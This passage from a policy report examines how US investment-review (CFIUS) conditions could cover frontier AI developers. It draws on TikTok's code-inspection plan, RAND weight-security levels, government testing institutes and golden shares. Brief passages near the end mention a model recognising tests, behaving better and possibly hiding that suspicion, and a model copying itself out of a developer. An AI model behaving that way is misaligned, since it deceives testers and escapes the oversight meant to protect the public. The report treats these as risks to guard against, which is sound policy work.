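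The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) summarises the TikTok proposal. A separate American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would control Americans' data and run the app in the United States, and the government would approve its key managers. ByteDance could see Americans' private data only under special protocols, though it would still receive public posts and some technical data.

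The subsidiary would have three directors, all approved by the government and none with ties to ByteDance or TikTok. Christopher Simkins, an expert witness for TikTok, said in a declaration in the U.S. Supreme Court records (2024) that the directors would owe their legal duty to the US government. The Defense Department uses similar boards at foreign-owned contractors, but the parent company usually gets at least one seat on those boards, while ByteDance would have had none.

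Under the inspection terms, TikTok would give its source code (the instructions that programmers write) and an inventory of every component to Oracle, the American cloud company that would host the app. Oracle would have 180 days for a first review. It would scan the code automatically, compare any open-source parts with the public originals and have engineers read selected sections. It would then compare each update with the version it had already reviewed.

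Inspectors would also run the finished program in a secure environment to see how it behaved. Only Oracle and the new subsidiary could install it on the servers that Americans used, so ByteDance could not substitute an unreviewed version. A second outside firm would check the work of both, and the government could demand more security tests at any time.

This inspection would have included TikTok's recommendation engine, which uses machine-learning models to choose videos for each user. The draft therefore came close to requiring outside inspection of an AI system. But the inspectors would have looked for security flaws and Chinese interference. It would not have been a breach if the engine harmed teenagers simply because it was good at holding their attention.

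The government could also order TikTok to suspend its American service if, for example, the company used unreviewed code or broke the rules on private data. TikTok called this remedy unparalleled in a CFIUS agreement.

### Why the government refused

The government's most basic objection was that it did not trust ByteDance. Some American data would still reach China, and ByteDance executives would still have influence over the American business. Officials also doubted that the new subsidiary would resist pressure from its parent and believed they lacked the visibility and resources to monitor compliance.

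David Newman, a senior official, concluded in a court declaration that "perfect review" of the platform's code "would be an impossibility". ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that the platform contained 2 billion lines of code, compared with about 50 million for the Windows operating system. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years even if the code never changed, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

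Newman also argued that even a perfect review would not be enough. TikTok employees can use a feature called heating to show a chosen video to more people. They might use it to promote a popular singer or to spread Chinese propaganda. The code would be identical in both cases, so inspectors could confirm that the feature existed without learning why someone had used it.

Officials also found the power to suspend the service too narrow, because they could use it only after detecting one of the specified breaches. They wanted to be able to act on their own assessment of the security risk, including on intelligence they could not share with the company.

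### TikTok's reply

Simkins, who had set up code reviews for CFIUS while in government, called the comparison with Windows misleading. The 2 billion lines covered TikTok's servers as well as the app on people's phones, while the American iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. Simkins also argued that a program's structure matters more than its length. Automated tools do much of the reviewing, and after the first review, inspectors can concentrate on changes to the code.

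Simkins replied that the American subsidiary would have to approve each heating campaign before any video in it was boosted in the United States. Each campaign would have an identification number, and Oracle and an independent monitor would check the records against written policies. The subsidiary's board, Oracle or the government could call for an audit at any time.

Simkins had the stronger argument about code size, because nobody checks large software by having people read every line. Newman's point about heating is harder to answer. Records can show who promoted a video and when, but a monitor would still have to recognise propaganda presented as ordinary marketing. The reply also depended on Oracle being willing and able to spot problems, and officials were still unconvinced after long technical discussions with the company.

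### The court rulings and the joint venture

Congress ended the negotiation in April 2024 with a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban from January 2025. TikTok challenged the law and offered the draft agreement as a less restrictive alternative.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024. It deferred to the government's judgement on whether Oracle's review was adequate, and held that TikTok would lose even if every disputed fact were resolved in the company's favour. The court therefore did not decide whether the inspection plan would have worked. It also warned that a government power to halt a major communications platform would itself raise free speech problems. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk to Americans' data.

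President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while the parties worked out a sale. In January 2026, a new joint venture took over protecting American users' data and securing the app. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. The venture, which has a majority-American board, is to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Oracle also helps review the source code. ByteDance's side kept some commercial activities, including advertising and online shopping.

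The venture kept much of the technical plan that the government had rejected in 2022. The main difference is that ByteDance no longer owns most of the business that Oracle inspects. This suggests that officials objected less to code review itself than to relying on it while ByteDance was in control. That inference is uncertain, because a different administration approved the venture and its full security terms are not public. Unlike under the earlier plan, Oracle is now also a part owner of the business it inspects, which gives it a reason to overlook problems.

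### Applying the TikTok plan to AI models

The control over installation would also work well for AI. A mitigation agreement could require a developer to run its public models only on approved servers, and to install a new model on them only after testers had finished examining it. The testers would not have to take the developer's word that the model on sale was the one they had examined. The company in Oracle's position would often be Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which host leading models but also own stakes in their developers, so a second inspector, as in TikTok's draft, would be even more useful.

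The rough equivalent of the inventory of components would be a record of a model's training data, training methods and intermediate versions. A developer could give testers this record so that they could trace a problem to its source. The right to demand further tests would also be valuable, because new types of attack may appear after the parties have signed.

Reading the code would be much less useful for a large AI model. An expert can usually work out what a section of source code does, but nobody can yet reliably predict a large model's behaviour by reading its weights. The source code shows how the developer trains and runs the model, which can reveal security flaws, but not whether the model will help someone build a weapon. Testers would have to depend mainly on running the model, whereas running the software was a relatively small part of TikTok's plan.

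Testers of AI models would also lose the main shortcut that made Oracle's task manageable, which was concentrating on the lines of code that TikTok had changed. A short round of extra training can slightly change a large share of a model's weights, and comparing the two versions will not show what the model has learned. Testers would have to repeat many of their tests after each significant update. A 180-day review period would hardly work for companies that release new models every few months.

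Newman's objection to heating applies even more strongly to general-purpose models, because almost everything they can do has both good and bad uses. A model that can find software flaws for a company's security team can also find them for a thief. An agreement would therefore need to cover how the developer monitors its customers, as well as what the model can do in a test.

TikTok's draft failed largely because the company under inspection belonged to the suspected adversary. In most AI deals, the developer would be American and the foreign investor would hold a minority stake, so officials could more easily rely on the developer to keep the investor out. But if the aim is safety, the developer itself is under scrutiny, and it makes money by releasing models quickly. Like any inspected company, it would be tempted to show testers only what they asked to see.

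A power to suspend an AI service would be easiest to defend if the agreement tied it to events officials could verify, such as the release of an untested model. TikTok accepted a power of that kind. The D.C. Circuit's warning about free speech would still matter, because millions of people use chatbots to find information and write. A developer could argue that a broader power to switch off a chatbot whenever officials judged it risky would give the government control over what those people could read.

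## Writing evaluation and security terms that can be verified

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund pays $2 billion for 2 percent of an American frontier developer. The fund also gets a board observer, who can attend meetings but not vote, and that seat lets CFIUS review the deal. If CFIUS clears the deal with conditions, officials may have to decide years later whether the developer kept its promises. They can do so only if each term states what the developer must do, by when, and what evidence will prove it. In its guidance on mitigation terms, CFIUS likewise expects companies to make their controls "operational and measurable".

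### Adapting terms that CFIUS already uses

Several conditions listed in CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 would need little rewriting for AI deals. A rule that only authorised people may use certain technology would become a list of employees who may handle the model weights. A rule on segregated networks would become a duty to keep the weights on systems that the fund's staff and the developer's ordinary office computers cannot reach. Some companies also had to notify the government, and wait to see whether it objected, before changing where they stored data. An AI developer would have to do the same before copying its weights to a new data centre.

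A requirement to keep facilities in the United States is simple to check but could be expensive. A developer that serves European customers from European data centres needs copies of its model weights there. The agreement could therefore require the developer to keep unreleased models in the United States but let it run released ones at named sites abroad.

The observer seat creates a risk that network controls cannot stop. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A single slide about a new training method could give the fund something valuable even if its staff never accessed the weights.

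CFIUS's 2025 conditions included limits on communication between the American business and its investor, and approval of visits by foreign nationals. For the $2 billion deal, a government-approved security officer could remove technical details from the board papers before the observer received them, and the observer could leave the room for technical items. An auditor could compare the original and edited papers with the minutes. The auditor would have no record of private conversations between directors and the observer, so this term is only partly verifiable.

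Inspection rights and audits also carry over to AI deals, but they are more useful for security than for evaluation. An inspector can see whether a server room is locked and a log is complete. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work, which the agreement has to arrange in advance.

The wording matters as much as the choice of measure. A negotiator in a hurry might write:

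> The Developer shall take all reasonable steps to protect its model weights, in line with industry best practice.

Officials would struggle to prove a breach of this clause, because the developer could always point to a competitor with the same weakness. A checkable version might read:

> The Developer shall keep every copy of the weights of a Covered Model on the systems listed in Annex A. Two people named in Annex B must approve each transfer to another system. The Developer shall record each transfer within 24 hours and give the Auditor the full record within five business days of a request.

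An auditor can search the developer's storage for copies outside the listed systems, and can pick ten transfers at random and ask to see both approvals for each. But the developer could comply fully even if the listed systems were easy to hack, so the agreement also needs a security standard for those systems.

### Security levels for model weights

The best-known standard comes from the research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The standard defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and lists controls for each. Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it. The first two levels are mostly good ordinary practice, and level 2 does not cover insider threats.

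| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added controls | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, insiders, industrial spies | Restricted central storage; approval by several people for sensitive access; break-in tests by elite outside teams | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors | 4 |
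| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | 8 |

At level 3, an auditor would begin by finding every copy of the weights and everyone who has access to them. The auditor would check that employees use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, that several people approve sensitive requests, and that staff investigate unusual activity. The developer would also have to show the results of break-in tests in which outsiders had access to its designs and code. The auditor could then check whether the developer had fixed the weaknesses they found.

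At level 4, the auditor would also examine hardware. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the equipment around them lets out no more than one gigabyte an hour. A thief would need about 2,000 hours, or 83 days, to copy everything, which gives the developer time to notice. The auditor could test the limit by trying to send data out faster. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

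The agreement should require the developer to pass every category of the audit rather than reach an average score. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, since a thief needs only one forgotten copy of the model on a poorly protected server. The agreement could also let the developer replace a listed control with an equally good one, because RAND regards its lists as a rough tool and accepts that the best setup varies by company. The monitoring agency should approve each substitution in writing, because exceptions could otherwise gradually replace the standard.

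In the $2 billion deal, the fund belongs to a foreign government that may have skilled hackers, so level 4 is the natural goal. Level 4 also calls for vetting investors such as the fund. But it is much less convenient than level 3 and slows a company's work much more, and RAND generally recommends putting one level properly in place before investing in the next. The agreement could require level 3 within 12 months and level 4 within 30 months, with work on slow items such as new hardware starting at once.

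Meeting level 4 would not guarantee protection against state hackers. Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer. An audit can establish that the developer has the agreed controls, but experts disagree about how much protection those controls provide.

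Level 5 was not yet achievable when RAND published its report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for it, written for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading developers. The requirements are additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, which many security teams already use. This makes them easier to turn into contract terms than RAND's lists.

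The task force aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft leaves major questions open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help. The draft also does not yet include measures designed specifically to stop an AI model from copying itself out of the company, although many of its defences against foreign spies would help. The developer in the example could not promise to meet level 5 today. However, it could agree to have an auditor compare the plans for any new data centre with the draft before construction begins, because many of the building and hardware requirements are very hard to add later.

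### What the government testing institutes do now

A negotiator can base evaluation terms on the practice of the American and British testing institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with other developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing after release and in classified facilities.

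Developers therefore already accept most of the access that a safety condition would require, which makes it harder for them to argue that such access is impractical. The centre's capacity is a bigger concern. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its reports on AI models.

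The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress inconvenient findings, while others hope that the move will bring the centre more influence and money. If a mitigation agreement relied on the centre, political officials could press its testers to treat one developer leniently or another harshly. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill to establish the centre in law advanced through a House committee in June 2026. A legal basis would make it safer to name the centre in an agreement that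 lasts for years.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. But the institute has no legal power to require developers to hand over a model, so it depends on their goodwill.

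That access can disappear quickly, as events in September 2026 showed. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The institute regained access after 17 days.

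A binding term could have stopped Anthropic from skipping the British tests by choice. It would have been much less useful against the White House request, because the US government would be a party to the agreement and could waive the term. If the developer in the example wants British testers, the agreement should state in advance that they may have the models, and should name a substitute tester in case the US government later withdraws permission.

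### Designing evaluation access

#### Which models need testing

A testing threshold based on computing power is the easiest to audit, because the developer's records show how much it used to train each model. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold would let increasingly capable models go untested. A threshold based on capabilities is closer to the danger, but someone has to test each model to determine whether it crosses the threshold.

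Short screening tests could solve part of that problem. In October 2026, the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale produced it through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A developer could train its model to refuse the questions in a known test, so the screening should use a version of the model without safeguards.

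A mitigation agreement could not easily use the government's own threshold because it is secret, and an auditor without a security clearance could not check whether the developer had applied it correctly. Under an executive order from June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified measure of their cyber capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

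In the $2 billion deal, the terms could cover any model that was trained with more than a stated amount of computing or that reaches a stated score on listed screening tests. The monitoring agency could add other models by written notice. These terms would cover a small model with unusual capabilities without forcing the developer to submit every minor product.

#### How long before release

The executive order provides for up to 30 days of government access to a covered model before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. Thirty days would also be reasonable in the example. They should be counted back from the first use by anyone outside the company, because a developer could otherwise give a model to hundreds of business customers and call it a preview.

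Internal use needs its own testing deadline. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to get more and more of their models' economic value from automated research inside the company. A developer might use a model internally for months before releasing it to customers, giving it access to the company's code and perhaps to its own weights. The agreement could require testing to start within 14 days after more than 100 employees begin using a covered model. An auditor can check the number of users in the login records.

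The parties must also decide what happens if the testers run late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory government testing under which developers could release a model if the testing centre missed its deadline. It concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the centre could keep up. But without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a company's products indefinitely. A fair compromise would let the developer release the model after the testers have had 30 full days of access, and add a day for each day the developer failed to provide what they needed.

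#### How much access testers get

Testers who can only send questions to the finished product learn how well its safeguards work, but less about what the model could do without them. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so testers also need a version that lacks them. If testers have the right to train the model further, they can find out how much more dangerous a skilled person could make it.

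Giving testers deeper access creates a security risk, because each tester with a copy of the model is another target for thieves. Testers could instead work on the developer's secure systems, under the same access rules as its employees. The developer could then watch the tests, so the agreement should forbid it from using what it sees to prepare the model for testing.

The agreement should also set the computing budget for evaluations. Britain's institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber risks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer could give testers all the access they asked for but so little computing power that they found nothing. The agreement could require the developer to supply a specified amount free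 of charge, and to raise it in step with its largest customers' use.

#### Who tests and who sees the results

CAISSI is the obvious first choice in an American agreement because it can use classified information and already works with the main developers. Its budget is small, so the agreement should also list substitutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards under the executive order. These centres could do the same job here, since they do not depend on developers for money and many have experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Private testing firms are another option, but the monitoring agency should choose the firm even if the developer pays.

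The testers should send their full report to the developer and the monitoring agency at the same time, so that the developer cannot soften it first. The fund and its observer should not see it, since a detailed account of how to misuse a model would be useful to a hostile state. The public could get a short summary giving the tester's name, the length and type of access, and the number of serious problems unresolved. Confidentiality rules restrict what CFIUS officials can release, so the developer would have to publish the summary.

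#### What happens after a bad result

A test changes little if the developer can ignore the results. NIST describes the current agreements as a way to encourage voluntary improvements, and testers could not block a release even under the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined.

A ban on public release would be the strongest response, but it has the weakest legal link to the fund's investment. A more defensible term would require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before release, either by fixing the problem or by having its chief executive sign an explanation of why it was going ahead. The fund would receive no technical information about the model until the testers had confirmed a fix. The developer could still release a dangerous model, but its leaders could not later claim they had not known about the problem.

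### Draft terms for the $2 billion deal

The six obligations below combine these choices. The agreement itself could provide for the consequences shown, in addition to any legal penalty.

| Duty | Evidence | Verifier | Deadline | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fund and all unlisted people away from the weights | Access list, transfer records, a search for stray copies | Independent auditor | From closing; checks every quarter | Observer seat suspended until the auditor confirms a fix |
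| Reach RAND level 3, then level 4 | Site inspection, break-in tests, proof of repairs | Independent auditor | 12 and 30 months after closing; yearly audits | Repair plan within 30 days; no copies at new sites until the repair is complete |
| Keep technical matters from the observer | Full and edited board papers, minutes, list of contacts | Security officer, with audits | Before every board meeting | Observer misses the next two meetings |
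| Give testers each covered model, with and without safeguards | Testers' signed record of the access they received | CAISSI or a listed substitute | 30 days before outside use; 14 days after wide internal use | Each missing day extends the testing period |
| Answer every serious test finding | Written answer, signed by the chief executive if there is no fix | Testers and monitoring agency | Before release | No technical information about the model for the fund |
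| Report suspected theft or unauthorised access | Incident log, compared with security alerts | Monitoring agency, with audits | Within 24 hours of discovery | Extra audit at the developer's expense |

Of the six, the two testing duties have the weakest legal link to the deal, so they would depend most on the developer's consent.

Some of the consequences deliberately fall on the fund even when the developer is at fault, because an investor that could lose its observer over poor security would have a reason to press the developer to improve it. But a developer that disliked having an observer might welcome the suspension, so the agreement also needs consequences that the developer would want to avoid.

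### Limits of a passed test

The model that customers use may differ from the one the testers examined. The developer could give the testers a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. An auditor could later detect a swap by comparing it with the fingerprint of the model on the public servers. Developers often run compressed versions to save money, and each version would need its own fingerprint.

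A fingerprint of the model's weights would not reveal changes to the rest of the system. The developer could give the same weights access to a web browser, a customer's files or a team of other AI agents, and the system could then do much more than it did in the tests. The agreement should require a new test if the developer adds a major tool or removes a safeguard, or if further training raises the model's screening scores by a stated amount. To avoid constant retesting, small updates could go ahead with a notice to the testers.

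A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Testers can reduce this risk by using realistic tasks and records from actual use, and by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. The agreement could also give them access to the model's written reasoning, where it may mention that it suspects a test. None of these methods is certain to work, since a capable model might hide its suspicion. The draft should therefore include the right to test after release, which the American centre already has in its voluntary agreements.

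Security standards also become outdated. RAND expected its recommendations on AI-specific defences to change quickly, and the level 5 standard is only at version 0.1. If the agreement required only the 2024 edition, the developer might still pass audits in 2030 with defences that attackers had learned to beat. If it required "the latest standard", an outside organisation could change the developer's legal duties without the developer's consent.

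Even a good test can only show what the testers found with the time and tools they had, so their certificate should describe the test rather than call the model safe. For example, it might state that a team of eight spent 30 days trying to get the model to attack a simulated power grid and did not succeed. The developer should have to repeat that wording if it mentions the test in its advertising, because customers could easily mistake a government test for a guarantee.

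### Amendment, expiry and the investor's exit

The parties can keep the terms current by putting details that change often into annexes. The main text would contain the duties, and the developer, the fund and the government would all have to sign any change to it. The annexes would list the approved systems, screening tests, scores and security standards. The developer and the monitoring agency could update the annexes by exchanging letters, without involving the fund, because it should not know the details of the developer's defences.

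A new edition of a security standard could take effect after six months unless the developer objected. If it did, an independent expert whom both sides had named in advance would decide, and the old edition would apply in the meantime. This would prevent either side from getting its way by delaying, though the developer might object to every expensive change.

The terms should also be adjustable as the deal changes. Some of CFIUS's 2025 conditions required the government's approval before a foreign investor could increase its stake or rights. If the fund later wanted to appoint a voting director or send its engineers to work with the developer, officials could tighten the terms before approving the change.

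An expiry date would fit the current administration's preference for limited agreements. The testing duties in the example could last for three years and then continue only if the fund still had its observer and if officials explained in writing what risk remained. A fixed date would tempt the developer to hold back its most sensitive model until just after it. To prevent this, the duties should cover every model whose training began before the expiry date, whenever the developer released it.

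The agreement must also define when the fund has left. Selling its shares does not always end a foreign company's influence, as with G42 and Cerebras. In the example, the exit should count as complete only when the fund has given up its shares, its observer and any contract that gives it technical information or special access to the models.

Some duties should continue after the observer seat ends. The fund would have to return or destroy any technical documents, and the former observer would have to keep the developer's secrets for several more years. The fund would still be barred from accessing the weights. The general security standard and the duty to report thefts could last another 12 months, because what the observer had learned about the developer's staff and systems might still help hackers. The limits on board papers would end with the seat.

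If the fund sold its shares, the duties to submit models for testing and to respond to the findings would probably end too, except for tests already under way, because the fund could no longer create much of a risk. A developer that was tired of outside testing could therefore look for an American buyer for the shares, since a 2 percent stake in a successful AI company is not hard to sell.

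## Placing government-approved directors and golden shares

The draft terms for the $2 billion deal cover only situations that negotiators could foresee. They would not stop the developer from dissolving its security team, for example, or from moving its best researchers to a new company outside the agreement. A government-approved person inside the developer could hear of such a plan early and might be able to block it.

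### Six instruments

The table lists six instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest. The exact powers and duties vary by agreement, so the entries describe typical arrangements.

| Instrument | Who appoints | What the holder sees | What the holder can stop | Duties owed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board observer | The company, with government approval | Board papers and meetings | Nothing, but can alert officials | The government, under the agreement |
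| Security officer | The company, with government approval | Daily operations and access records | Visits, transfers or access that need the officer's approval | The employer, and the government under the agreement |
| Security director | The company or its owners, with government approval | Everything the board sees | Little alone, unless the agreement grants a veto | The company and its shareholders, and the government under the agreement |
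| Government security committee | The board, from approved directors | Compliance reports and sensitive projects | Decisions that the agreement reserves for it | The same as a security director |
| Proxy holder or voting trustee | The foreign owner, with government approval | What the owner's representatives would otherwise see | Anything the owner's votes could stop | The government under the agreement, and the owner's legitimate financial interests |
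| Golden share | The government holds the share | Any proposal that needs its consent | The decisions listed in the company's charter | The government |

The observer in the table reports to the government, unlike the one the foreign fund would get in the $2 billion deal.

The security officer ranks low but may know the most, because they work at the company every day while a director may attend only a few meetings a year. The officer's weakness is that the company controls their pay and career. When CFIUS considers a penalty, it looks at whether the officer had enough authority, access and independence, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. A developer that gave the job to a junior employee who could not see the server logs would therefore risk a larger fine.

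Company law requires a security director to be loyal to the company and its shareholders, while CFIUS expects the director to put national security first. These duties rarely conflict over a clear breach, because the agreement legally binds the company. They are more likely to conflict over a choice the agreement leaves open, such as whether to release a model that has passed its tests but still worries the director. CFIUS expects security directors to promptly report any conflict between their security duties and their other posts at the company. An agreement should also state that the director may share confidential company information with officials, so the company cannot sue over it.

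Proxy holders and voting trustees exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. A proxy agreement transfers only those rights, while a voting trust also transfers legal title to the shares. At foreign-owned defence contractors, the owner usually has a say only in major decisions, such as selling or dissolving the business.

A proxy holder's power depends on the size of the foreign stake. If a foreign company bought all of an AI developer, its proxy holders would control the board. In the $2 billion deal, a proxy holder would have at most 2 percent of the votes. That would keep the fund out of the developer's affairs but give the government almost no influence over safety.

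### The company that lost its security director

In 2024, a company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors. The company's national security agreement required a security director and a government security committee, but the removals left the director's post vacant and the committee defunct. CFIUS found that the company had breached the agreement by failing to ensure that anyone could carry out the director's and committee's oversight duties.

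The settlement also ended an investigation into whether the company had broken the agreement by transferring intellectual property to third parties. Treasury has not named the company or said whether the suspected transfers happened while the post was vacant. A security director is supposed to catch such transfers, so the timing would matter in judging how much harm the removals did.

Majority shareholders can usually replace directors under American company law. The agreement made the removals costly but evidently did not prevent them. The company paid the penalty, though the shareholders who arranged the removals presumably bore much of the cost through their shares. A penalty of that size would barely affect a frontier developer that raises tens of billions of dollars at a time.

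An AI agreement could make the government-approved director harder to remove by requiring the developer to write the post into its charter, with a rule that nobody can remove the director without government consent. It could also bar the developer from giving its foreign investor any technical information while the post is vacant, so that both would want to fill it quickly. Officials would need a deadline, because they could otherwise hold up the partnership by refusing to approve anyone. For example, a candidate could take office automatically if officials did not object within ten business days.

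### The U.S. Steel golden share

The U.S. Steel agreement gave the government much stronger powers. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase in January 2025, after CFIUS warned that the Japanese company might cut American steel production because of its interests elsewhere. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal in June on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement.

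As part of that agreement, U.S. Steel issued a golden share, a special share that gives a government a veto over named company decisions. According to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, the government can block:

- cuts to the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- a change to U.S. Steel's name or headquarters
- a move of its legal home out of the United States
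- transfers of production or jobs abroad
- significant purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions on closing or idling plants, trade, labour and foreign sourcing

The veto over plant closures closely matches the risk that CFIUS identified. It is hard to see how the company's name affects national security.

The share pays no dividends and carries no other votes, but it lets the government appoint and remove one director. A separate government security committee of three independent directors supervises compliance and approves important decisions on trade measures. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders know its terms mainly from company statements and securities filings.

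Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025) contrasts the Nippon Steel deal, in which the government appoints a director itself, with the usual practice, in which companies choose their own board candidates and the government can reject them. CFIUS has often obtained vetoes, but over a narrower set of decisions than in this deal. Plotinsky, a former Justice Department reviewer of foreign investments, told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the US government.

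The vetoes are also in U.S. Steel's charter. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that the charter makes any listed step taken without consent "null and void". Under an ordinary mitigation agreement, the government has to seek a remedy after a breach. A similar charter rule on removing directors might have kept the security director in place in the $8.5 million case.

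#### Who holds the veto

The charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name, or to a person he designates, for as long as he is president. Under any other president, it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. This wording does not support the White House's claim, reported in Spotlight PA's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), that the share belongs to "whoever the president is".

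In November 2025, Trump delegated the vetoes to William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) also appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the department's Investment Accelerator, as the government's director. The Accelerator helps investors get large projects through regulation faster. Both appointments last only while the two men work for the government, unless the president decides otherwise. A director whose seat depends on his government job would find it hard to defy the administration.

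#### The one known use

In September 2025, U.S. Steel announced it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the president would use the golden share to block the decision, according to WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). U.S. Steel reversed the decision later that month and declined to discuss the White House's account. The government therefore appears to have prevented the stoppage by threatening a veto, without formally issuing one.

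The American government won at Granite City within weeks, before the company had carried out its plan, whereas Canada spent more than two years in court in the Stelco case before it settled.

The intervention's benefit to national security is less clear. The Granite City plant had not made its own steel since 2023, and U.S. Steel had promised not to lay off any of the plant's roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. The protection for Granite City also expires in 2027, and for the company's other plants in 2035, while the golden share has no end date.

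The share has since affected the company's dealings with the United Steelworkers union. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law that the veto on moving jobs abroad gave the union protections it would otherwise have had to bargain for. But the share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants within the United States, which was the union's main fear. Velazquez also called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president who was not consistently pro-union (*United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal*, reposted by Portside, 2026).

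In November 2026, the United Steelworkers and US Steel reached a tentative contract covering more than 10,000 workers, with $4.5 billion of investment at unionised sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). No public evidence shows whether the golden share helped the union get the contract.

### Safety powers at OpenAI and DeepMind

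The best example of a safety body with power over an AI developer came from state attorneys general rather than investment review. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan, and they used that power to obtain safety terms.

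OpenAI agreed that the new company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce risks and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could observe the company's board meetings but was not a board member.

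The committee's power to halt any release is broader than CFIUS could easily justify, because the attorneys general did not have to connect it to a foreign investor. The committee also has a technical focus that a typical security director lacks. But the foundation chooses the committee's members, and at the time of the restructuring every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the same people could be responsible for both launching a model and stopping it. There appears to be no public case of the committee halting a release.

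The attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's commitments in court. Other governments would struggle to copy this method because most developers are not controlled by a charity, and OpenAI needed approval only because it wanted to restructure. Still, the episode shows that a leading developer will accept an internal veto over releases when it badly wants an official's consent.

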